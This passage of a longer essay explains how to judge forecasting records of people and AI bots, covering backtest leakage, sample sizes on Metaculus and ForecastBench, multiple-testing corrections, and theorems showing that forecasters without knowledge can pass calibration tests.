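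Even so few leaks could matter, because each forecast draws on many results. If each forecast used twenty results and the leaks fell at random, 28% of forecasts would include at least one leaked page. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, so the true share may be much lower. But the lead is only 0.003, and leaks would produce all of it if they reduced the squared error by 0.1 on 3% of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, whose writers run live contests for bots, describes this as the best-supported claim to match superforecasters, but not as conclusive. It also notes that several bots developed with strictly separated backtests, including AIA Forecaster, later did well on live questions.

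AIA Forecaster was tested live on 64 prediction markets between 15 and 26 August 2025, and it scored 0.1002. Leakage was no longer a concern, but with so few questions, one surprising outcome could move the average score by up to 1/64, or about 0.016, which is five times the system's lead in the backtest. Its makers said that 64 markets were too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus. No superforecasters took part, so even clearly beating the market would not have confirmed the claim from the backtest.

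## How long a record must be to rule out luck

A good forecaster often loses to a worse one on a single question, so a record must include enough questions for luck to average out. AIA Forecaster's 64 live markets were too few. The number needed depends on how much better the forecaster is and on how much luck moves the score from one question to the next.

### The standard error of a lead

Take two forecasters who answer the same *n* questions, and subtract one score from the other on each question. The average of these differences is the lead, and their standard deviation, *s*, measures how widely they scatter around it. If the questions are independent, the variances add up, so the total of the differences has a variance of *ns*². The average is the total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*² and leaves *s*²/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error:

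standard error of the lead = *s* / √*n*

The standard error is roughly how much the lead on one set of questions differs from the true lead, which is the lead the same forecaster would have over an endless supply of similar questions. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. In 95% of such tests, the true lead falls within about two standard errors of the observed lead, a range statisticians call a 95% confidence interval.

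In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their records on the site, with a team of ten bots (*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson, 2026). The score on each question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. If the bots gave the actual outcome 58% and the Pros gave it 70%, the bots lost 19 points.

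Over 99 questions, the bots trailed the Pros by an average of 1.25 points, with a 95% interval for the difference from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points to either side of the average. For 99 questions that is 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is 1.82 points and the standard deviation is 1.82 × √99, or about 18.2 points per question. The average gap is tiny by comparison, since the Pros would gain 1.25 points by saying 70% where the bots say 69.1%.

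If the two teams were equally good, the Pros would still lead by 1.25 points or more about one time in four. Metaculus therefore does not claim that the Pros were really better, but it also warns against calling the result a tie. The interval makes a five-point lead for the Pros unlikely. But showing that the teams are within one point of each other would take at least (1.96 × 18.2)², or about 1,270 questions, even if the observed gap were exactly zero.

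### How many questions an edge takes

An examiner can turn the formula round and work out the length of a test before running it. By convention, a lead is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by luck one time in twenty when two forecasters are equally good. If the true lead is δ, the observed lead scatters around δ. For it to clear the bar 80% of the time, δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the bar, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

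*n* = (2.8 *s* / δ)².

With the spring figure of 18.2 for *s*, the formula gives these lengths:

| True lead (points per question) | Questions needed | Seasons of 99 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26 | less than 1 |
| 5 | about 100 | 1 |
| 2.5 | about 420 | 4 |
| 1.25 | about 1,700 | 17 |

With only 99 questions, a true gap of 1.25 points would be statistically significant about one time in ten. At three seasons a year, Metaculus would need almost six years to confirm a gap of that size, and by then the bot makers would have replaced their models many times.

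The seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. By the same formula, fifty questions can reliably detect only a lead of seven points or more. The threshold is higher for a contest between individuals, because their scores vary more than a team's. In the spring bot tournament, the top ten bots had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9 over up to 297 questions, but their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus could not tell which bot was best. On fifty similar questions, the intervals would be about 21 points wide. A Cup can separate strong forecasters from weak ones, but the order of its top ten is weak evidence of who is better.

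The scatter also changes from season to season. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed the Pros by 20 points, and the interval for that season implies a standard deviation of about 42. With that much scatter, detecting a 20-point gap takes only 35 questions, whereas detecting a gap of 1.25 points would have taken almost 9,000. The scatter probably fell because the two teams' forecasts had become more alike.

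A smaller gap can be weaker evidence that two teams are equal if it is measured less precisely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by only 0.26 points in the next season, with a p-value of 0.935. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the teams are equally good. Together, the gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring. The summer result therefore rules out less than the spring result, and is compatible with a true lead of six points for either team.

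The formula works for any score that an examiner can average. The Center for AI Safety's bot beat the Metaculus crowd by 0.0018 in Brier score on 177 questions. Suppose two forecasters typically differ by ten percentage points, one saying 70% and the other 80%. The second forecaster's squared error is 0.05 lower if the event happens and 0.15 higher if it does not, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. Confirming a lead of 0.0018 would take (2.8 × 0.09 / 0.0018)², or about 20,000 questions, roughly a hundred times as many as the Center used.

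These calculations are unreliable when a forecaster's worst mistakes are rare. Suppose each event on a list has a 3% chance of happening. An honest forecaster says 3% every time, and a reckless one says 1%. The reckless forecaster scores 2 points more than the honest one whenever an event doesn't happen and 110 points less when it does, so he does worse in the long run. But on fifty independent questions there is a 22% chance that none of the events happens. His record then shows the same small gain fifty times, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The examiner would conclude that he is certainly the better forecaster. No statistic computed from the record can reveal a disaster that has not happened yet, so the examiner has to look at the forecasts themselves and work out how many points he would lose if one of the events happened.

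### Questions that depend on one event

Suppose that ten of a contest's fifty questions, on subjects such as the oil price, shipping, grain exports and a summit, all depend on whether two countries at war agree a ceasefire by June. A forecaster who correctly guesses that they will gets all ten right. A coin flip would get that one guess right one time in two, whereas ten independent coin flips would all come out right one time in 1,024. An interest-rate decision can link questions about mortgages, bank shares and the dollar in the same way.

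Including the ten questions at full weight makes the average less certain than it would be with the other forty alone. If the two forecasters' differences on the ten always move together, the sum of those differences has a variance of 100*s*², compared with 10*s*² if they were independent. The other forty questions add 40*s*², for a total of 140*s*². The average is then as uncertain as an average over 50²/140, or about 18, independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5 among the ten, it is equivalent to 26 independent questions. It would be better for the examiner to delete nine of the ten, leaving 41 independent questions. Giving each of the ten a tenth of the normal weight has the same effect.

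In its bot tournament, Metaculus gave less weight to questions whose outcomes might be linked. When it repeated the analysis without those weights, the same ten bots came out on top, but the eighth and tenth swapped places. In the comparison with the Pros, it gave full weight to all 99 questions, which it had drawn at random from each week's list. If some of those questions depended on the same events, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the published interval.

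The differences between the two forecasters' scores have to be independent from one question to the next. If both forecasters give the same probabilities on every ceasefire question, their scores change by the same amount and the lead stays the same. But if one has a different view of the war and ten forecasts reflect that view, the score differences on those ten questions are not independent.

Comparisons between models can be linked in the same way. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, each pair using the same model at two levels of reasoning effort, and the bot with the higher level won every time. If each pair were an independent coin flip, the probability of that would be 1 in 256. But all sixteen bots answered the same questions, as Metaculus points out, so a few outcomes that happened to favor the higher-effort bots could have decided several pairs at once.

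Near-certain questions lengthen a record but add little evidence. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions about future events. Half of the forecasts on its prediction-market questions concerned events whose market price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100. Competent forecasters give nearly the same answers to such questions, so their scores hardly differ unless a surprise occurs. If half of a claimant's 1,000 questions are near-certain, the record provides roughly as much evidence as the other 500 would alone.

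### The best of many records

A stockbroker who knows nothing about shares can build a perfect record by post. He writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the right tip, and again tells half of them the share will rise and half that it will fall. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct tips in a row.

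The person who received ten correct tips may work out that the odds against getting them all right by luck are 1,023 to 1. That is correct if the broker wrote to no one else. But a brilliant broker would have sent the same ten letters, so no analysis of them can expose the trick. The evidence is in the 2,036 letters that went to other people. Someone who seals every possible prediction and opens only the right one is using the same trick.

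Honest people can produce the same illusion. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or 62%.

Luck raises the winner's score in a contest in the same way. In the spring 2026 Cup, 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. If all 54 were equally skilled, we would expect the luckiest to finish about 2.3 standard errors above the average. The scores of the spring bot tournament's winner had a standard deviation of about 32 points per question, judging from its confidence interval. At that rate, the standard error over fifty questions is 4.5 points, so the luckiest of 54 equally skilled forecasters would average about 10 points above the others. That is about two thirds of 14.8, which Metaculus describes as a very good peer score against its users.

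A single entrant can also get many chances to succeed by luck. Suppose he checks his record after each of ten equal batches of questions and announces success the first time his lead is significant at the 5% level. He will succeed by luck 19% of the time, not 5%. An examiner prevents this by fixing the number of questions in advance.

The choice of measure matters too. In the spring comparison, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions. If each team were equally likely to win a question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the teams' average scores were too close to show which team was better, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus had settled on the average in earlier seasons. Someone free to choose the measure afterwards could have reported whichever result they preferred.

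### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With *m* tests, each at a threshold of 5%/*m*, the chance of even one false success is at most *m* × 5%/*m* = 5%. For 1,000 coin guessers the threshold becomes 1 in 20,000. Ten correct calls are no longer enough, but fifteen are, since luck produces them one time in 32,768. A lone guesser needs five, so testing 1,000 guessers instead of one adds only ten flips to the required record.

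Correcting for the number of entrants requires a similarly modest increase in data for average scores. With 1,000 entrants, a lead has to reach 4.06 standard errors rather than 1.96, which roughly triples the number of questions needed. The correction is mainly a problem for someone who has finished collecting data and can't add more.

After the spring tournament, Metaculus surveyed bot makers and tested 33 features of the bots for a connection with high scores. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. After correcting for the 33 tests, Metaculus could not rule out that all four were flukes. The strongest connection was with the use of GPT-5.4, then a leading OpenAI model. It may well be real, because earlier seasons had also shown that the choice of model matters.

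Bonferroni's rule guards against even one false success, which is a severe standard when someone tests hundreds of entrants and can tolerate a few errors. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false successes among the results declared significant. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps for a rate of 5%:

1. List the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
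2. Compare the *k*th on the list with *k* × 5%/*m*.
3. Find the last one that is at or below its limit, and accept it along with everything before it.

Dominus applied this method to 527 ForecastBench entries, testing whether each was more or less accurate than the market price the benchmark supplied with each question. At a 5% false discovery rate, 442 were worse than the price and none was better. The method is lenient when real differences are common and strict when they are rare. With 442 entries passing the test, the p-value limit for the last one is 442 × 5%/527, or 0.042. If only one entry passed, its p-value would have to be below 0.000095.

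Two entries came close to showing an advantage over the market. Cassi, an AI system, had a p-value of 0.004, and the median of a group of superforecasters had 0.017. Of the 527 entries, 437 were clearly worse than the market without a correction. Dominus calculated that if the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, 2.5% of them, or about two, would appear to beat it by luck.

Dominus could not apply Bonferroni's correction because it required a p-value of 0.000095 or lower. The p-values came from redrawing each entry's questions at random 2,000 times, which cannot give a value below 0.0005. An examiner who expects to make many comparisons needs a method that can give smaller p-values, as well as more questions.

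Dominus nevertheless argues that readers may accept the two p-values without correcting for the 525 other hypotheses, because other people had singled out these two entries weeks earlier. This argument is sound for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had named Cassi in July because of its high place on the same leaderboard, so many of the questions used to test Cassi in August had also helped to select it. A clean test would count only questions that resolved after the institute named Cassi.

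### Testing the same entrant again

Metaculus avoided that problem when it chose the bots to face its Pros. It ranked all the bots on questions that the Pros did not answer, put the top ten on a team, and compared that team with the Pros on 99 other questions. Cassi had the fourth-highest total of any bot on those 99 but was not on the team, because it had not ranked in the top ten on the earlier set. If Metaculus had picked the team by results on the 99, it would have picked bots whose high scores were partly luck, and the team would have looked better than it was.

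Anyone who reports only the best of several systems should also say how many there were. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own in the tournament, and the best finished 18th. Several companies enter more than one system. Preseen had at least two near the top of the same tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists three submissions from Torchcast at the top of a preliminary leaderboard.

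A large field can make a rank look more impressive than it is if most entrants barely took part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, which put it in the top 7%. But it was also 37th among the 51 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. People who answer only a handful of questions seldom collect enough points to rank highly, so counting them overstates the competition. Ranking by average score would create the opposite problem, because a forecaster could rank highly after answering few questions. FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 questions in the spring bot tournament, and its average would have put it in the top five, but it came 41st because Metaculus ranks by total points.

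The most convincing remedy is to test the same entrant again on new questions. The person who called ten coin flips correctly was the best of 1,000, but he is the only candidate in the second test. His chance of repeating the result by luck is therefore 1 in 1,024, with no correction needed for the number of candidates. Similarly, the stockbroker's eleventh tip to his last client has only an even chance of being right.

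Metaculus tested bots that differed only in the service they used to search for news. A different service led from one season to the next, and none had a significant or consistent advantage. Someone who looked at only one season could have recommended its leading service because of an advantage that did not last.

Top places in the Cup have been somewhat more stable. According to Astral Codex Ten, four of the spring 2026 top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer Cup. Two were people (benshindel and MarcosO) and two were AI systems (manticAI and laertes). If all 54 regular forecasters had returned and their ranks were pure luck, about two of the ten would have repeated on average, and four or more would have repeated about 7% of the time. This is mild evidence that the top ten are better than the other regulars, and the summer standings could still change.

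Later standings support it a little. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) lists laertes first, benshindel second and manticAI fifth on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring but had fallen to about 40th when Astral Codex Ten reported the standings. It finished outside the top five, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That fall does not show that the spring result was only luck, because the top finishers in a noisy contest tend to be both skilled and lucky, and only the skill carries over to the next contest.

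Rankings on ForecastBench, where entrants answer far more questions, seem steadier. Dominus cites an analysis of market questions in which about 70% of the top quarter stayed there once entries had been running for 50 days, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The Forecasting Research Institute waits 50 days before it puts an entry on the main leaderboard. Its preliminary leaderboard shows results after 225 questions based on economic and other data series have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. The institute considers even these early rankings robust.

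Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but by April only one was. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in questioning the models' lead. Even so, a lead that disappears within a month is poor evidence of superiority.

AI systems are harder to retest than people because a bot can keep its name while its maker replaces the model. Metaculus lets bot makers update their bots during a season, so two good results under one name may belong to two different systems. Freezing the bot prevents this, but if a frozen bot fails the second test, it may have been lucky the first time or its knowledge may have gone out of date. To help tell which, the examiner can hold the second test soon after the first and run another frozen model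 of the same age alongside the bot.

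## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test

A record of thousands of questions can rule out luck without showing that the forecaster knows anything. Since the 1990s, mathematicians and economists have studied how well a person can do by choosing forecasts cleverly, with no knowledge of the events. Such a person can be almost certain to pass many natural tests.

In a town where it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of those days. Someone who has noticed the pattern says 0% before each dry day and 100% before each rainy one, and she is perfectly calibrated too. A calibration test gives both the same score, although only her forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

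The man who said 50% was lucky, because he would have failed if it had rained every day. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass without even knowing how often it rains. If he may choose his forecasts partly at random, he can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes.

### Calibration without knowledge

The randomness is essential. Suppose the forecaster follows a fixed rule, and an opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever the rule gives 50% or less and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast differs by at least 50 percentage points from how often it rains on the days with that forecast. A forecaster who draws lots avoids this, as long as the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the draw.

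*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) derives the result from Blackwell's approachability theorem, which concerns steering an average towards a target in a repeated game. For yes-or-no outcomes, the forecaster can apply this idea by keeping a record of how its past forecasts compared with the outcomes and using it to choose the next forecast.

1. The forecaster divides the scale into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and always announces the midpoint of a band.
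2. If he has never used some band, or if the share of rainy days in a band has so far been within its limits, he uses that band.
3. Otherwise he looks for two neighbouring bands, the lower with too much rain and the upper with too little. Such a pair always exists. The lowest band can only have had too much rain and the highest too little, so the error must switch somewhere in between.
4. He draws lots between the two, favouring the band with the smaller accumulated error.

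Suppose he has said 25% on 20 days, of which 8 were rainy, and 35% on 30 days, of which 6 were rainy. The two bands meet at 30%. At that rate, the lower band would have had 6 rainy days and the upper band 9, so the lower has 2 too many and the upper 3 too few. For his next forecast, he says 25% with probability 3/5 and 35% with probability 2/5. If it rains, the lower band's error grows by 0.7 if he said 25%, and the upper band's error shrinks by 0.7 if he said 35%. Because 3/5 × 2 equals 2/5 × 3, these effects on the sum of the squared errors cancel on average, apart from a remainder of less than 1. The same happens if it stays dry.

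After *T* days, the sum of the squared errors is therefore at most *T* on average, no matter how the weather is chosen. With ten bands, this means the rain frequencies fall outside their bands by at most √(10/*T*) on average, which is 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and about 3 after 10,000.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) proves that *N*³ periods are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/*N*. For an error of one percentage point, that is a million periods, or about 2,700 years of daily forecasts. The guarantee holds even if the weather is chosen to defeat the forecaster, but calibration is much easier in ordinary weather.

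A forecaster who knows the probabilities can also stay calibrated while hiding most of what he knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, and compares three sets of forecasts over the same ten days.

| Forecasts | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Calibrated | Brier score |
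| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful (80% and 20%) | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | yes | 0.16 |
| Coarse (60% and 40%) | 3 of 5 days | 2 of 5 days | yes | 0.24 |
| Extreme (100% and 0%) | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | no | 0.20 |

The coarse forecasts are calibrated but hardly better than saying 50% every day, which scores 0.25.

Jain and Perchet also show why someone might deliberately make forecasts less informative. For example, the owner of a financial website might earn more when users stay to do their own research. Suppose the owner knows that the market has a 5% chance of rising on some days and a 95% chance on an equal number of days. On 5% days, the website forecasts 15% eight times in nine and 85% otherwise. On 95% days, it forecasts 85% eight times in nine and 15% otherwise. The market then rises on 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, so users who check only calibration won't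 detect the distortion.

### Sandroni's theorem

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a whole class of tests besides calibration, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The literature's usual characters are Alice, who runs the test, and Bob, who claims to be an expert. Suppose twenty horses run a race. Alice asks Bob to name the horse least likely to win, and she fails him if it wins. That horse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of winning, so an expert who knows the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time. If Bob knows nothing about horses, he can draw a name from a hat. Whichever horse wins, he had a 1 in 20 chance of naming it, so he also passes 95% of the time.

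Sandroni's theorem generalises the hat example. Suppose that Alice's test ends after a fixed number of days and uses only Bob's forecasts and the outcomes, and that a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then Bob can randomise his forecasts so that he passes with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes, whatever the outcomes, even if he knows nothing about what he is forecasting.

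A short proof in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) treats the test as a game between Bob and an imaginary opponent called nature. Bob picks a theory, which is a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history. Nature picks the law that generates the weather. Bob tries to maximize his chance of passing and nature tries to minimize it, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

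1. Let nature choose first and show Bob its choice. If nature chooses at random between several laws, the combination is itself a law. For example, tossing a coin between a year of constant rain and a year without rain gives a law that puts the first day at 50% and every later day at 100% or 0%.
2. Bob announces nature's law as his theory. It is the truth, so he passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
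3. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game loses nothing by choosing first, as long as he can choose at random. What Bob can secure by replying to nature, he can therefore also secure, or come as close to as he likes, with a lottery over theories that he fixes before nature chooses.
4. This one lottery works against every law, including laws that fix the whole sequence of wet and dry days in advance. Bob therefore passes with almost the same probability on every possible sequence.

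Hart had used the same argument for calibration in 1995. He calls it obvious that Bob has a good reply to each strategy, but a big surprise that a single strategy works against all of them.

The theorem needs each of its assumptions.

- A truthful forecaster passes whatever the truth is. Without this, step 2 fails, because nature could choose a law under which even the truth does badly.
- Any mixture of possible laws is also a possible law. Otherwise nature could mix laws in step 1 and leave Bob without a single true theory to announce.
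- The test has a last day. Bob's chance of passing then changes smoothly as nature changes its law, which the minimax theorem requires. In 2008 Eran Shmaya extended the result to tests that never end, using a deeper theorem about infinite games.
- Bob knows the test, because he has to design his lottery for it. No lottery passes every test of this kind at once, so Alice gains something by surprising him. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that she gains little by drawing her test at random from a known set. If each test in the set is certain to pass the truth, Bob can prepare for the whole set and still be almost sure of passing.

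*Calibeating* (2022) points out that the minimax proof shows that a suitable lottery exists but not how to find it. For calibration, the bookkeeping above is enough to find one, but for other tests it may be very hard. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that would take a great deal of computation to manipulate. An examiner could rely on that difficulty, much as users of a hash function rely on it being hard to reverse.

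### Judging a whole theory

In all these tests, Alice looks only at the forecasts Bob made along the history that actually occurred. Statisticians call such tests prequential. Olszewski and Sandroni's nonmanipulable test requires Bob to hand over his whole theory on the first day, including the forecasts he would make after histories that never happen.

A simplified version shows why this helps. Alice uses Bob's theory to find the smallest number n for which the theory gives at most a 1% chance that the weather begins with n or more dry days and it rains later. She fails him if this happens, so a true theory fails the test at most 1% of the time. If Bob's theory is that every day is a coin toss, n is seven, since seven dry days in a row have a chance of 1 in 128.

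Now suppose that Bob draws his theory from a lottery. The critical length is finite for every theory, so some length, say *m* days, is long enough for 99% of the theories in the lottery. Whatever lottery he chooses, Bob therefore fails with a probability of at least 99% if the weather stays dry for *m* days and then turns wet. To calculate the critical length, Alice needs to know what Bob would have forecast if the dry spell had continued, and a prequential test doesn't include that information.

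The full test checks for infinitely many patterns instead of one, and a true theory is certain to pass it. For any lottery Bob uses, the sequences on which he is sure to fail form a "large" set in the topological sense. But a set can be large in that sense and still have probability zero. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant Bob is likely to fail. They point out that, for any finite list of laws, he can arrange to pass with near certainty under every law on the list. In the simplified version, he fails only if the weather opens with a dry spell that may be extremely long.

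The test also can't have a deadline. If Alice had to stop after 1,000 days, Bob could submit a theory with a 2% chance that the first rain falls on day 1,001. The critical dry spell would then be longer than 1,000 days, so she could never fail him in time. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that Bob can manipulate any test in which every pass becomes final after a finite number of days, even if the test judges his whole theory. This includes any exam with a closing date.

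### Limiting what the truth can be

Alice does better if she already knows something about how the outcomes arise. Suppose she knows they are tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, and Bob claims to know the bias. He names it, she tosses the coin 10,000 times, and she fails him if the share of heads differs from his figure by more than one percentage point. If he is right, he passes at least 95% of the time. If he picks a figure at random, he passes about one time in fifty.

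Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply here, because a mixture of coins with different fixed biases is not a coin with a fixed bias. But suppose Alice has to allow for the possibility that someone drew the bias at random before the first toss. Statisticians call such processes exchangeable, because the order of the outcomes carries no information. One possible truth is now that the bias was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Alice must pass this theory when it is true, even though it amounts to a statement of ignorance about the bias. Someone who forecasts by it starts at 50% and gives heads a chance of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses.

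Sandroni and Shmaya prove that this small concession makes every finite test manipulable again. With infinitely many tosses, Alice can use a test that Bob cannot manipulate, because she can work out the exact bias from the tosses and use Bob's forecasts to work out the distribution he claimed it was drawn from. A long enough finite run lets her estimate the bias as precisely as she likes, but Bob can still manipulate the test.

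For coins, the failure does little harm. Someone who starts out knowing nothing and follows the running frequency ends up forecasting as well as the expert, so his advice is worth having by the time he passes. If the possible laws are unrestricted, nobody can learn them all this way, but an ignorant Bob can still pass any prequential test that reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true law.

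### Comparing two forecasters

Bob will find it much harder to pass if Alice tests him alongside a second forecaster, Dana, who knows the true probabilities. Alice compares the two using a likelihood ratio. For each question, she divides the probability Bob gave to the actual outcome by the probability Dana gave to it, then multiplies the results. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their total log scores.

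Suppose the true chance of rain is *p*. Dana says *p* and Bob says *q*. The ratio is multiplied by *q*/*p* if it rains and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, so on average it is multiplied by

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

The ratio starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average, whatever Bob says. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 100 at most 1% of the time, and here the same limit applies to the highest value the ratio ever reaches. Bob's chance of ever being ahead by 100 to 1 is therefore at most 1%, and no lottery can improve it. But Dana's lead keeps growing as long as their forecasts differ. If the true chances are 80% on some days and 20% on the others, and Bob always says 50%, she should be ahead by about 100 to 1 after 24 questions.

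In *On comparison of expert*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) set out three properties that a fair test for comparing two forecasters should have. It should treat both forecasters alike, and it should never prefer the other forecaster to one who has the true probabilities. If an event happens that one forecaster considered possible and the other impossible, the one who considered it possible should have some chance of winning. They prove that essentially only one test has all three properties. That test picks a winner if the likelihood ratio grows without limit in one forecaster's favour, and otherwise leaves the comparison undecided.

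An earlier test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein picks whichever forecaster is ahead in the long run, however small the lead. Suppose Dana correctly gives the first event a 90% chance, Bob gives it 100%, and they agree on everything afterwards. If the event happens, as it does nine times in ten, Bob stays ahead by a factor of 1.11 forever, and the test wrongly names him the better forecaster. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test would not pick either forecaster.

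An examiner can't use a verdict that comes only after infinitely many questions, so *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) adapts the test to give a running level of confidence in each forecaster. For any margin of error, there is a fixed number of questions *K* that holds for every law and every strategy. With high probability, either Bob, who knows nothing, forecasts within that margin of Dana, the expert, on all but *K* questions, or Alice ends up almost certain that Dana is better.

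Beating another forecaster doesn't show that the winner is good, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky illustrate with two bad forecasters. A fair coin decides whether it rains each day. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain, and the other always gives 10%. After twenty days, ten of them rainy, the likelihood ratio favours the 60% forecaster by about 18,000 to 1, although neither forecaster knows the true chance.

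Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test (2008) uses a second forecaster in another way. Alice groups the days by both Bob's and Dana's forecasts, rather than by Bob's alone. One group, for example, contains the days on which Bob said 60% and Dana said 80%. In Jain and Perchet's ten days, the truthful forecast was 80% and the coarse one 60% on four days, and it rained on three of them. On the four days with forecasts of 20% and 40%, it rained once. Over a longer period the frequencies would approach 80% and 20%, so the coarse forecaster would fail a test that he would have passed alone.

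A forecaster who states the true probabilities is sure to pass cross-calibration, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only under a topologically small set of laws. But the test needs a lot of data, because two forecasters with ten bands each produce 100 combinations, and three produce 1,000. The test also disregards combinations that stop occurring, so if two forecasters disagree only on the first day, and the outcome proves one of them wrong, both can still pass.

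### Contracts that only an expert would accept

Alice could also offer Bob a contract, described by Olszewski and Sandroni, that pays him for his theory and fines him if he fails her test. Suppose the payment is $1,000, the fine is $10,000, and a true theory fails 5% of the time. A real expert expects to gain $500, so he signs. If Bob can manipulate the test, he expects to gain almost as much, so he signs too. If the test is nonmanipulable, then however he chooses his theory, there is some sequence of outcomes on which he is almost certain to lose $9,000. He refuses if he judges a contract by the worst that could happen, but a less pessimistic charlatan would accept.

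*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) explains why such contracts fail when expertise consists only of knowing probabilities. The contract must be worth signing for every expert, including one who thinks two outcomes are equally likely. A charlatan with a hunch that they are equally likely has the same beliefs and faces the same payments, so he will sign too.

They then suppose that an expert is someone who knows how to find things out. Of two theories about a drug, one gives its trial a 75% chance of success and the other gives it 25%. An expert can run a $50 pilot study that points to the right theory three times in four, and a charlatan can't. Alice pays $450 to anyone who signs her contract. The signer names the outcome he considers less likely and pays a $1,000 fine if it occurs.

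The expert runs the study and names the outcome that it makes less likely. That outcome has a 1 in 4 chance if the study is right and a 3 in 4 chance if it is wrong. The study is right with probability 3/4, so he pays the fine with probability 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. After an expected fine of $375 and the cost of the study, he is left with $25 on average, whatever he believed beforehand. A charlatan who considers the outcomes equally likely would expect a fine of $500 and lose $50 on average, so he refuses.

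A charlatan with a strong opinion is harder to deter. If he is convinced the trial has only a 30% chance of success, he expects to make $150 and signs the contract. These payments deter only charlatans who give both success and failure more than a 45% chance. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and turn away every charlatan. To attract an expert, a contract must be a good deal under some belief he could reach through research, and some charlatan could hold that same belief without doing any.

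### What this means for real records

These theorems rule out a fixed standard that every true expert would meet and ignorant people would not. Calibration to within three points over thousands of questions is therefore weak evidence of expertise, even if the examiner watched the forecaster make every forecast. Collecting all the forecasts before the first outcome makes manipulation harder, because the bookkeeping method uses results to correct itself as they come in. But a forecaster who correctly guesses the overall share of yes answers can still be calibrated by giving that number every time.

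The theorems do not give an ignorant forecaster a way to meet a fixed accuracy requirement, such as a Brier score below 0.10. They assume that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities always passes, but on a list of coin tosses even those probabilities score 0.25 and fail. Passing still means little unless the examiner knows how hard the questions are, which again requires a comparison with other forecasters.

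Despite these theorems, an ignorant forecaster should expect to score worse than an informed rival on the same questions under a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 80% and he says 50%, his expected Brier score is worse than that of a rival who says 80% by 0.09, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. The random choices that help him pass a calibration test increase his expected loss. If he says 25% or 75% with equal chances, his average forecast is still 50%, but his expected score is worse than the rival's by about 0.15.

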